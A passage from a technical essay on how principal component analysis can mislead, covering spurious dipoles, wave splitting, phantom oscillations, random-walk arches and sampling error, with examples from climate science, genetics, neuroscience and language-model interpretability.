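An artificial example can therefore show that PCA can produce a spurious dipole, but not that this one is spurious. Climatologists needed evidence about how the ocean works to decide that. Cassou and colleagues now count the dipole as one of the two dominant modes of year-to-year variation in the Indian Ocean. They attribute it to a feedback in which winds and sea temperatures reinforce each other. The feedback needs particular wind and upper-ocean conditions in the east that last from spring until autumn, which explains why the dipole peaks in autumn and collapses before winter. In autumn data the dipole is the first EOF rather than the second, although its exact shape depends on the years included. It has also developed in some years without any influence from El Niño.

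Researchers still disagree about how independent the Indian Ocean Dipole is of El Niño. Zhang, Du and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying impacts of ENSO and internal variability on the Indian Ocean Dipole*, attribute over 60% of the temperature variance associated with the dipole to processes within the Indian Ocean and about a third to El Niño and La Niña. *Revisiting ENSO/Indian Ocean Dipole phase relationships* (2017) proposes a simpler account in which the Pacific drives much of the dipole and the remaining events are the ocean's seasonal response to random weather. Landi and Liguori (2025), in *Revisiting null hypotheses for ENSO-IOD relationship*, point out that the dipole's strong correlation with El Niño makes the question hard to settle. The dipole still counts as a mode, but the case for it rests much more on the feedback, its seasonal timing and the individual events than on its rank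 among the EOFs.

### One cause in several components

A travelling wave is the standard case of splitting. If s is the position along a line and t is time, a wave moving to the right is

cos(ks − ωt) = cos(ks) cos(ωt) + sin(ks) sin(ωt).

The right-hand side contains two fixed patterns, a quarter of a wavelength apart, each multiplied by a score that changes with time. The patterns are perpendicular over whole wavelengths, and their scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance over whole cycles. PCA therefore returns two components, each with half the variance, although there is only one wave. Because the variances are equal, any other pair of these patterns a quarter of a wavelength apart would explain the same variance.

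The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a large disturbance of tropical rain and wind that usually starts over the western Indian Ocean and moves east. Meteorologists track it with two principal components of combined wind and cloud data. When they plot the two components' scores against each other, the point circles the origin as the disturbance travels, and its distance from the origin gives the disturbance's strength. Someone who interpreted each component separately might infer two rainfall mechanisms in different places and miss that both components describe one moving disturbance.

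A single phenomenon may need more than two components. *On the Interpretation of EOF Analysis of ENSO, Atmospheric Kelvin Waves* covers a family of waves that travel along the equator. The first six EOFs all belonged to these waves, in three pairs with two, three and four wavelengths around the globe. A phenomenon that occurs at several sizes needs components for each size, and this is probably also true of the Madden–Julian Oscillation.

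Components that split a single cause can have very different variances, so a search for pairs with similar variances can miss them. The same study found such an unequal pair in temperatures along the equator. The first EOF there is the El Niño of the eastern Pacific, and the second is a variant called El Niño Modoki. The first explains about six times as much variance, yet during El Niño events the two scores often rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, as they would in a moving wave. Together they give the longitude of the warmest water. Many researchers had treated the two patterns as separate kinds of El Niño, but they can be, at least in part, a single patch of warm water moving along the equator.

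A cause can also split across components if it changes position only once. In the mid-1970s, the northern end of the Atlantic pressure seesaw shifted east. Tremblay (2001), in *Can we consider the Arctic Oscillation independently from the Barents Oscillation?*, imitated this shift with a toy model on a nine-by-nine grid. A southern square and a northern square, each three cells wide, alternated between +1 and −1 from year to year, always with opposite signs. After 20 of the model's 40 years, the northern square moved from the north-west to the north-east.

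There was only one seesaw, of constant strength, but PCA returned two components. The first, with 83.3% of the variance, was a seesaw whose northern end covered both positions. The second, with 16.7%, was an east–west dipole between the old position and the new one. The correlation between the two scores was −1 before the jump, +1 after it, and zero over the whole period. When Tremblay moved the jump to year 10, the first score also grew at the jump and the second shrank, so a reader could easily think the seesaw had strengthened.

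In the real data, the second component corresponds to the Barents Oscillation, an east–west dipole that another researcher had described as a separate mode a year earlier. Its score correlated with the AO's at −0.29 from 1949 to 1976 and at 0.40 from 1977 to 1999. The change of sign fits Tremblay's explanation, but the shift probably accounts for only part of the Barents pattern. The correlations are far from −1 and +1, and the pattern also appeared in data from before the shift alone, though it was poorly separated from the neighbouring component.

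In the toy model, the old and new positions of the northern square overlapped slightly. Without the overlap, the two components would explain 75% and 25% of the variance, and the covariance matrix of the three squares would be proportional to that of x, y and z. So the same matrix, up to scale, can come from two independent causes that PCA has merged or from one cause that has moved.

### Two features in a language model

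The same algebra applies to activations. Suppose a model represents French text by the direction (1, 0) and formal text by the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 53° away. Each feature is active on half the tokens, independently of the other, and the activation is the sum of the active features' contributions. A feature with strength 2 when active has variance 1, and one with strength 4 has variance 4.

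For features with variances v₁ and v₂ and a cosine c between their directions, the two eigenvalues are

λ = ½ [v₁ + v₂ ± √((v₁ − v₂)² + 4v₁v₂c²)].

Here c = 0.6. If both features have variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. If French instead has variance 4, the eigenvalues are 4.42 and 0.58.

| | Variance explained | Angle to French | Angle to formal | Score's correlation with French | Score's correlation with formal |
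|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, first component | 80% | 27° | 27° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal strength, second component | 20% | 63° | 63° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| French twice as strong, first component | 88% | 7° | 46° | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| French twice as strong, second component | 12% | 83° | 44° | −0.33 | 0.94 |

The squares of the two correlations in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, because nothing else varies in this example.

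With equal strengths, the texts at the two ends of the first component would be formal French and informal English. Those at the ends of the second would be formal English and informal French. The model in the example has no contrast between formality and French, just as the ocean with two overlapping sources had no dipole. But a researcher who read the texts at the ends of the second component could conclude that the model treats formality and French as opposites.

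When French is twice as strong, the first component is nearly the French direction. The second component's score correlates at 0.94 with formality, so it would make a good formality detector. Calling it "formality" would be misleading for steering, however, because its direction is 44° away from the formal direction. Adding one unit of it to an activation adds 1.24 units of formality and removes 0.87 units of French, so someone who used it to make the model's French more formal might find the output drifting into English.

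Language data show similar mixing. The directions that Zhao and Thrampoulidis found in real text each carried parts of several word categories.

Shai and colleagues' transformers clearly show splitting, because each hidden process occupied two components. There may be another example in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), where arousal occupied several components. That case is weaker because arousal is a category from psychology, and the model may have several mechanisms for what people describe with one word.

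Something like Tremblay's jump could also happen in a language model, since Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2's truth direction for statements containing "not" was almost perpendicular to the one for plain statements. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of plain and negated statements, subtracts the average of each kind and runs PCA, and that truth has the same strength in both. The components are then the sum and the difference of the two truth directions. Both scores rise with truth in plain statements, but one rises and the other falls in negated statements, so they are uncorrelated over the whole set. The researcher could easily name one component "truth" and look for a separate meaning for the other. Plotting the scores separately for plain and negated statements would reveal the relationship, but the researcher would have to think of dividing the data that way.

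Ambaum and colleagues' comparison between pressure and wind suggests another check. If one layer passes its activations to the next through a matrix W, a feature along f arrives along Wf, but principal components do not generally carry over this way. If W doubles the second coordinate in the example with equal strengths, the old first component, (2, 1), arrives as (2, 2), at 45° to the horizontal axis, while the first component of the new activations lies at 61°. A mismatch like this is a reason to doubt that the component is a feature. A match is weaker evidence that it is one, because a rotation carries mixtures over too. In a transformer, the residual stream also passes much of its content from layer to layer unchanged, so the same mixture could easily appear as a component in neighbouring layers.

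## Waves and arches that come from smoothness

PCA splits a travelling wave into two fixed wave patterns. It also produces wave patterns from data in which nothing oscillates, as long as nearby places or moments are more alike than distant ones. Researchers have found such patterns in weather maps, gene maps, recordings of neurons and the training of neural networks. They now find months arranged in a circle and years along a curve inside language models, where the same explanation may apply.

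### How distance alone produces waves

Imagine weather stations evenly spaced around a ring, and suppose that the covariance between two stations depends only on the number of steps d between them. Call it c(d). To find out whether a wave cos(kj), where j numbers the stations, is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, multiply the two. At station i the product is

Σ c(d) cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) Σ c(d) cos(kd) − sin(ki) Σ c(d) sin(kd),

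where the sums run over every separation, clockwise and anticlockwise. The stations d steps away on either side have the same covariance with station i, but their sines have opposite signs, so the last sum is zero. The product is therefore cos(ki) times a number that is the same at every station. That makes the wave an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λ = Σ c(d) cos(kd).

The same steps work for sin(kj), so most waves come in pairs with equal variance. Each wave must fit around the ring a whole number of times, which fixes the possible values of k.

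Suppose that there are four stations, each with variance 1, and that the covariance is ½ between neighbours and ¼ between opposite stations.

| Pattern around the ring | Eigenvalue | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.25 | 56% |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.75 each | 19% each |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.25 | 6% |

If neighbours had a covariance of −½ instead, the patterns would be the same, but the alternating one would come first, with 56% of the variance. The symmetry of the ring produces the waves, and smoothness puts the longest ones first. A long wave has similar values at neighbouring stations, so their positive covariances add up, while in a short wave they largely cancel.

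When the sites lie on a straight line, the ends disturb the sums a little, but with many sites the eigenvectors are still close to sines and cosines, as *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) explains. On a square grid, they are close to products of waves in the two directions. The JPEG format relies on this by using fixed cosine patterns, which are so similar to the principal components of pictures that the software does not need to run PCA on each picture.

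The length of the longest wave depends on the size of the domain. On a ring, exactly one full wave fits around the circle, and on a line, roughly half a wave fits between the ends. If we doubled the length of the line and let covariance fall off with distance as before, the longest wave would be about twice as long, even though the process behind the data had not changed.

### Buell's sequence on maps

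In 1975 the meteorologist C. E. Buell calculated the EOFs of imaginary data on a square, a rectangle and a triangle. The correlations in the data fell off with distance in the same way everywhere. The first pattern had one sign over the whole area and was strongest in the middle. The second divided the area into a positive and a negative half across its longest dimension, the third divided it the other way, and later patterns divided it into smaller and smaller patches. Lehr and Hohenbrink (2025), in *An illustrative introduction to the domain dependence of spatial principal component patterns*, explain that the first pattern peaks in the middle because the middle is, on average, closest to everywhere else. They repeated the exercise with random fields on a 20-by-20 grid, using 100 artificial datasets for each shape. Most of their ten leading patterns matched Buell's, though some ranked differently.

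The basin-wide warming and the dipole in the Indian Ocean are the first two patterns in Buell's sequence, which is also very common elsewhere. In 1986 Michael Richman reviewed published studies and found the sequence in unrelated work on rainfall, pressure and temperature. He used this finding to argue for rotating the components. Rainfall and pressure have quite different physics, but both tend to have similar values in neighbouring places.

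Lehr and Hohenbrink warn that these patterns make it risky to name a component after another map it correlates with. Suppose that the soil changes gradually from sand in the west to clay in the east. In a study area that is long from west to east, the second component would correlate strongly with the soil. In an area that is long from north to south, it would hardly correlate at all, even if the soil had the same effect in both. They therefore suggest comparing the components from areas with clearly different shapes or sizes. A pattern that comes from the shape or size of the area will change between areas, while one with a local physical cause should stay in the same place.

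### Arches in genes and neurons

The scores on a principal direction can look like a wave if the rows of the data table have an order, such as years or positions in a text. The direction itself cannot, because the coordinates of an activation have no natural order. The scores are, up to scale, eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between rows. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance along the sequence, these eigenvectors are waves. PCA subtracts the average row, which removes the pattern that has the same sign everywhere. The scores on the first direction then rise or fall from one end of the sequence to the other, and those on the second are high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse.

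In the simplest case, the first score is x = cos θ and the second is y = cos 2θ, where θ goes from 0° to 180° along the sequence. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. Ecologists call this shape the arch or the horseshoe, and see it in ordination, a technique that arranges sites by the species that live there. When the sites lie along a single gradient from wet to dry, the second score depends entirely on the first, although it can look like a second way in which the sites differ.

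The greenish warbler gives an example from genetics. Its populations form a ring around the Tibetan Plateau, but the two ends do not interbreed where they meet in Siberia, so genetically the populations form a line. Novembre and Stephens ran PCA on 62 genetic markers from birds around the ring. The first score followed a bird's position along the line and the second followed its distance from the middle, so plotting the two scores against each other gave a horseshoe. The third score had no clear relationship to geography.

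Novembre and Stephens were mainly targeting a famous set of maps that Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had made by running PCA on human gene frequencies across whole continents. Cavalli-Sforza's group had interpreted the gradients in these maps as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a grid that exchanged migrants with their neighbours at the same rate everywhere and had no large migrations. In ten separate runs, the first two components were perpendicular gradients. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or a bowl. In four of the ten runs, the first gradient ran from north-west to south-east, although the runs had independent histories. The gradients in the maps would probably have appeared without ancient migrations, though the simulations do not rule those migrations out.

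A significance test does not solve the problem. In another simulation, with 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations, a standard test found 12 of a possible 49 components significant. These components were more than sampling noise, but a single process, local migration along the line, produced all of them. A researcher who attributed each one to a separate historical event would have been wrong.

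In neuroscience, small differences in timing can have a similar effect. If every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal, but with its own strength and a small time shift, PCA returns one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its slope. This is because each small shift adds a multiple of the slope, as with the moving jet. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) describes this effect in recordings from a memory task, where the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. These two components were probably artefacts, because the neurons were recorded in different sessions and the timing of responses varied between them. A simulation in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) used identical bell curves with random time offsets,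 and its first two components formed a horseshoe.

Maxwell Shinn named such patterns phantom oscillations in 2023 and showed that smoothness and time shifts can each produce them. In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that nearly everything in the world changes slowly over time and space, so even very different datasets can have similar components. They also say that jPCA, a variant of PCA that neuroscientists developed to find rotations in neural activity, can find rotations where none exist.

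### Random walks and training runs

Pure chance can also produce these waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by a new random step each time. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other, and the squared distance between two positions depends only on the number of steps between them. For a long walk of n steps, the score on component k after t steps is proportional to

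cos(πkt/n),

and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore explains 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas closely. Someone who saw 76% of the variance in two components might conclude that the movement was nearly two-dimensional, when in fact every step went in a new direction.

Researchers who used PCA to plot how a network's parameters move during training had noticed that most of the variance lay in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, its curves were almost identical to those of a random walk, so the curves are not evidence of anything special about the training. The first component did have more variance than a random walk would give it, which suggests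 that the parameters drifted steadily in one direction. They also trained a much simpler linear classifier. By the middle of training, its variance was spread more evenly across the components, as in a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards a centre.

Two waves of different frequencies plotted against each other trace a Lissajous figure, which is easy to misread. For a random walk, plotting the first two components gives the arch, whose tip falls exactly halfway through the walk regardless of what happened at that point. Plotting the second and third components gives a curve that crosses itself. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the positions after about 167 and 833 steps land on the same point of the plot, so the walk appears to have returned to an earlier state even though the two positions are far apart in the full space.

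A bend in a plot of training might still mark a real change in how the network learns. One way to check is to rerun PCA on only the first half of training. A bend that comes from smoothness will move to the new halfway point, a quarter of the way through the original run, while one that reflects a real event should stay at the same training step.

### Months, years and states in language models

Language models contain similar shapes. When researchers plot the leading components of the activations for the months, they see a circle in the order of the calendar, and the years of history form an open curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other in text. They began with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts.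 The principal components of these vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of a table whose entry for words i and j is

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word alone. The entry is positive when the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The months therefore behave like 12 weather stations on a ring, and the longest pair of waves, one cosine and one sine, draws a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. For an exponential on a ring of length 2, the variance of the wave that fits n times is proportional to

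2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²),

where σ is the distance over which the association fades. The variance always decreases as n grows, so the circle comes first and the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. If the association fades slowly enough, the formula for 12 evenly spaced months gives the circle a little over 60% of the variance, so even a very prominent circle would need no further explanation.

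The same theory predicts the open curve for years, because years, like a line of stations, have two ends. It also applies to maps. Karkada and colleagues calculated the leading patterns for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The patterns were slow gradients across the country, much like Buell's but without his first pattern, which has the same sign everywhere. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in word embeddings and inside a large language model.

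The waves in the month embeddings reflect the time of year, which affects a large part of the vocabulary, and are not accidents of a small sample. When the researchers deleted every entry that paired two months from the table, the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. Many other words carry information about the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

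However, the circle reflects a pattern in the text, and a simple word-embedding model with no later layers has it too, so the circle alone doesn't show that a language model calculates with months. A successful linear readout doesn't show that the model calculates with the quantity being read out, either. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that a weighted sum of a few components could recover the dates of historical events and the latitudes and longitudes of places from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues prove that this should be easy whenever the components are waves and the slowest come first, because waves can add up to a straight line. With r components, the squared error falls roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places.

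The proofs apply only to word embeddings, but a large language model can also adapt a word's activation to its context. For example, "May" is ambiguous, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the activations for the months become more circular from layer to layer. Some of the circle's shape therefore depends on processing inside the model, although this doesn't show what later layers do with the circle.

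### Networks that compute with waves

Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) are the best example of networks that use waves to compute. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) describes a network that places the numbers on a circle, averages the vectors of the two numbers being added, and bases its answer on the direction of the average.

Addition modulo 5 shows why this works. The numbers 0 to 4 can be placed 72° apart on a circle, starting with 0 at 0°. The numbers 1 and 2 are then at 72° and 144°, so their average points towards 108°. The number 4 is at 288°, so averaging it with itself gives 288°, the opposite direction. Both 1 + 2 and 4 + 4 equal 3 modulo 5. The numbers 0 and 3 also add up to 3, and their average points towards 288° too. A network that assigns the same answer to each direction and its opposite will always be right.

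The evidence for this algorithm comes from changing the activations. In an experiment that Kitouni and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues chose points on a grid in the plane of the first two components and fed them through the rest of the network. The output changed from one slice of the plane to the next, as the algorithm requires. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that used five frequencies to add numbers modulo 113. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing other frequencies did little harm.

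Nothing in the training data indicated that 7 is closer to 8 than to 50, because each number was an arbitrary symbol that could be paired with any other. Smoothness would favour waves that go round the circle once, twice and three times, but the slowest of Nanda's five waves went round 14 times. Smoothness in the data therefore cannot explain the network's frequencies, although the symmetry of addition explains why it used waves at all.

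Kitouni and colleagues also studied a harder case, a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. In the first three components, the vectors for these numbers formed a helix. They knew about phantom oscillations and gave two reasons to think the helix was not one.

The first reason was that the network still made fairly good predictions with only a few leading components. This is good evidence that the network uses the space those components span, but phantom waves could produce the same result. If proton numbers lie along any smooth curve, the leading waves preserve most of the curve, so later layers can still tell the numbers apart. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether each wave has its own role.

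Their second reason, that the components had more structure than smoothness would produce, is better supported. In one plot of the first two components, even and odd proton numbers formed separate groups. Smoothness alone would make this alternating pattern the last component, as in the ring of four stations. There is a physical reason for the network to learn it, because nuclei with even numbers of protons or neutrons are usually bound more tightly.

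It is harder to tell whether smoothness explains the helix itself. On a line, smoothness gives every component a different frequency, whereas a helix with several turns needs two components with the same frequency. But the first three waves on a line also form a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the data that looked most like one. They then changed the helix and observed how the predictions changed, which gives more convincing evidence than the helix's shape. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the curves in the predictions. They linked these effects to two terms in a standard formula for binding energy, though they call the second link only likely.

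A wave that smoothness predicts is therefore no evidence of a mechanism, but a model may still use it. Training on text could produce the circle of months first, and later layers could then learn to count around it. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that suggests language models use such circles for modular addition, and a study in which a model used a smooth curve for its position in a line of text to determine when to start a new line. But Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition, so a model can have a circle of months without counting around it. A researcher could test this by asking a model which month comes five months after March, and replacing only the part of the activation in the plane of the circle with its value for April. If later layers count around the circle, the answer should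 change from August to September.

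## Sampling error and components that cannot be told apart

The cosine and sine patterns on a ring have exactly equal variance, so the data provide no reason to prefer them to the same two waves shifted slightly around the ring. Components with nearly equal variances present a similar problem, because researchers estimate the covariance matrix from a finite sample. The estimated eigenvectors may differ from the true ones by a degree, or by so much that a second sample would produce a different pattern, which researchers would probably give a different name.

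PCA returns a leading component even when the data have none. The University of Washington's *Seeking Structure in Data*, a chapter from a course for climate scientists, shows this with 20 uncorrelated noise variables, each with variance 1, so that all 20 true eigenvalues are 1. With 5,000 samples the estimated eigenvalues are nearly equal, but with 20 samples they fall steeply from the first to the last. In any small sample some direction happens to have a large variance, and PCA puts it first, but that direction changes from one sample to the next.

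### How far a sample can turn a component

In 1982 Gerald North and three colleagues gave climatologists a rule of thumb for this problem. If N independent values follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from them has a standard error of √(2/N) times the true variance. An eigenvalue is a variance, so its standard error is about

δλ ≈ λ√(2/N).

North's rule compares this error with the gap between the eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour. If the two are comparable, the error in the component is about as large as the neighbouring component, and the estimated directions can be arbitrary mixtures of the true ones. Climatologists draw each eigenvalue with an error bar and distrust components whose bars overlap.

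Suppose two components have eigenvalues 10 and 9. With 400 independent samples, √(2/N) is 0.071, so their error bars overlap, running from 9.3 to 10.7 and from 8.4 to 9.6. With 40,000 samples, the bars are a tenth as long and well separated.

The rule warns of an error in direction without giving its size. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, supplied a formula. If g is the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger, mixing between the two components typically turns each of them by

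√g / ((1 − g)√N)

radians. The true scores on two components are uncorrelated, but in a sample of N their correlation is typically about 1/√N in size, just by chance. That adds a spurious covariance of about √(λ₁λ₂/N), which turns the eigenvectors by roughly its own size divided by the gap λ₁ − λ₂. Dividing top and bottom by λ₁ gives the formula.

For eigenvalues of 10 and 9, the ratio g is 0.9. The error is 0.949/(0.1 × 20) = 0.47 radians, or about 27°, with 400 samples and under 3° with 40,000.

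The formula is an approximation for small angles, and at 27° it is already somewhat inaccurate. If we put the typical spurious covariance of 0.47 into the matrix and solve for the eigenvector exactly, the angle is 22°. With ten samples the formula gives 172°, which is impossible because two lines are never more than 90° apart. Such a result means the sample contains almost no information about the direction.

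A component can satisfy North's rule and still differ noticeably from the true one. Quadrelli and colleagues show that when two error bars just touch, the estimated first component has an expected correlation of about 0.94 with the true one, or an angle of about 20°, whatever the sample size. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9, the bars touch at about 720 samples. Later components are less certain than the first, even with equally wide gaps around them, because they mix with neighbours on both sides.

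Quadrelli and colleagues then applied the formula to winter sea-level pressure in the Northern Hemisphere, whose first EOF is the Arctic Oscillation. Their 168 months of data were equivalent to about 150 independent months. Mixing with the second EOF turned the first by about 8°, and mixing with all the others lowered its expected correlation with the true pattern to about 0.98. For a map of the air about 5.5 kilometres up, the expected correlation was 0.94, and they estimated that it would take three times as many months of data to match the accuracy of the pressure map.

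By this measure the Arctic Oscillation is well determined, but the strength of its Pacific centre varied considerably across examples of how the pattern might look in other samples. Ambaum and colleagues questioned the physical meaning of that same centre. A small error in the overall direction can therefore be concentrated in the disputed feature.

### A plane instead of two directions

Suppose the data with eigenvalues of 10 and 9 also have a third eigenvalue of 2. With 400 samples, the formula gives a tilt of less than 2° from each of the first two components towards the third, but a rotation of about 27° within the plane of the first two. The sample therefore determines the plane accurately but not the two directions inside it. Netlib's *Remarks on Clustered Eigenvalues*, from a guide to numerical software, explains that in general, when eigenvalues are close together, each eigenvector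 is very sensitive to small changes in the matrix, but the space those eigenvectors span is not.

Along a direction in the plane at angle θ to the first component, the variance is 10cos²θ + 9sin²θ. At 27° this is still 9.8, only 2% less than along the first component. It takes a large sample to reveal such a small difference.

Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, notes that components that cannot be told apart aren't meaningless and recommends treating them as a coupled pair, as meteorologists do with the Madden–Julian Oscillation. The circle of months in a language model should be treated the same way. It makes sense to name the plane that the two components span and describe how the months lie in it, but which months fall at the ends of "component 1" may depend on the sample. Rotating the components to meet a second criterion can pick out particular directions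 in the plane, which variance alone cannot do.

### Components that change places

Sampling error can also reverse the order of two components. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9 and 400 samples, the difference between the two estimated variances has a standard error of 0.95, almost as large as the true difference of 1. In about 15% of datasets of this size, the second direction has more variance than the first, and the estimated first component lies closer to the true second one.

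In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) counted such swaps in climate models. They used large ensembles, which are many runs of the same model with the same outside influences but slightly different starting conditions. The mechanisms are identical in every run, and only the weather differs. They looked at two Southern Hemisphere patterns, Pacific South American 1 and 2, which are the second and third EOFs of winter sea-level pressure. In a reconstruction of the real weather from 1950 to 2023, the shares of variance these patterns explain differ by only one percentage point. Even if every winter month in that record were independent, the estimated share for a component that explains a tenth of the variance would have a standard error of about one point.

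| Ensemble | Runs | Runs with the two patterns swapped | The same, after subtracting the ensemble average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3SM version 1 | 17 | 88% | 53% |
| E3SM version 2 | 21 | 86% | 48% |
| CESM version 1 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| CESM version 2 | 50 | 56% | 44% |

A run counts as swapped if its order differs from the order in the real weather. If the two patterns had equal variance in a model, chance alone would swap them in half the runs. The rates in the last column, which leave out the model's response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, are fairly close to that. A rate of 88% is too high for chance, so in this model, with those influences included, the second pattern probably has more variance than the first as a rule. The rates therefore reflect both sampling error and real differences between the models and the atmosphere. Shields and colleagues also warn that the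 percentages depend heavily on which runs one includes, and they ranged from 0% to 93% across 17 ensembles from a shared archive.

The ensembles also show that later components are much less stable. In three runs covering 1850 to 2100, Shields and colleagues calculated the EOFs of the North Atlantic for 100-year periods starting ten years apart. In every run, at least 88% of the correlations between periods were above 0.8 for the first EOF, the North Atlantic Oscillation, but at most 44% were for the third, the Scandinavian pattern, even though neighbouring periods shared 90 years. Climate change during the runs may have moved the patterns, so sampling error may not explain all of the instability.

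A simpler problem is that a component's sign is arbitrary, so two runs with the same pattern can produce maps with opposite colours, and averaging them would cancel the pattern. The usual remedy is to compare each component with a reference pattern and reverse it if the correlation is negative. Climatologists can match swapped components similarly, by choosing whichever of the first few components best resembles the reference. But Shields and colleagues report that different measures of resemblance sometimes choose different components, in which case someone has to inspect the maps.

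Interpretability researchers face both problems when they compare "the second component" across layers, training checkpoints or models. Two layers of one model share a residual stream, so their directions can be compared directly. Two separately trained models have unrelated axes, so researchers have to compare the scores that the same prompts receive in each model. In either case, a component's number does not reliably identify it, and a researcher who steers along "plus component 1" in a second model may produce the opposite effect from the first.

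### Counting independent observations

The N in these formulas is the number of independent observations. Successive months of weather resemble each other, and so do successive tokens of a text, so the number of rows in the data table overstates how much the sample can tell us. Climatologists replace it with an effective sample size,

N* = N(1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

where r is the correlation between one observation and the next. The square appears because variances and covariances are averages of products, and products of scores forget their past faster than the scores do. In Quadrelli and colleagues' pressure data, r² was about 0.06, which reduces 168 months to about 150. In the stratosphere it was about 0.2, which leaves about 110.

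If neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.9 along the two components, 40,000 tokens would count as about 4,200 independent tokens, and the error for eigenvalues of 10 and 9 would rise from under 3° to about 8°. The true error is probably larger, because the formula assumes that correlation falls by the same factor with every step, whereas a text usually keeps its topic, language and style to the end.

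Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how strongly tokens depend on their context in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximated each token's activation by a weighted sum of the activations of earlier tokens, and with 500 earlier tokens this accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would happen by chance, because the weights are fitted separately to each token. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, 500 random vectors would capture about 22% of the squared length of another random vector. The 80% is still strong evidence of dependence, but it is not a correlation that can be used in the formula for N*.

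Lubana and colleagues also found that the similarity between tokens a fixed distance apart changes with their position in the text, and that activations spread over more dimensions as the text goes on. Early and late tokens therefore have different covariance matrices. PCA on all tokens together describes an average over positions, which may not match the components at any one position.

Counting texts is often safer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction for data that come in groups, such as prompts written from the same template. The correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 290 independent ones.

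That divisor applies to averages. For the spurious covariance that turns components, ρ² replaces ρ, for the same reason as before. Suppose a researcher collects 400 tokens from each of 100 texts, and tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.5 along both components. The divisor is 1 + 399 × 0.25, or about 101, so the 40,000 tokens are equivalent to about 400 independent ones. The error for eigenvalues of 10 and 9 is again 27°. A contrast such as French versus English hardly varies within most texts, so its effective sample size is close to the number of texts.

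Some studies already count this way. *EpiKV* (2026), on how a reasoning model can discard parts of its working memory, uses the number of independent reasoning traces as its sample size, rather than the number of tokens. It makes claims about individual layers on a set of mathematics problems with 72 traces, but not on a contest set with 11. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), which explains the correlations between activations by hidden variables that persist through a sequence, measures those correlations at fixed positions over about 34 million separately generated sentences from an artificial grammar. Its sampling error therefore depends on the number of sentences.

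In the emotion study of Claude, averaging over many stories made each emotion's vector precise, but PCA still had only 171 points, one per emotion. If the emotions were independent draws, each eigenvalue would have a standard error of about 11%, so the first component's 26% of the variance would be uncertain by about three percentage points. With only the 45 emotions that people had rated, the standard error would be about 21%. These standard errors are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the emotion words rather than drawing them at random. Hollowell's second component stopped matching arousal when PCA was refit on the 45 rated emotions. A component whose eigenvalue is close to others could easily change that much in a smaller sample, but the choice of emotions changed too, and that alone might explain the result.

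### More dimensions than observations

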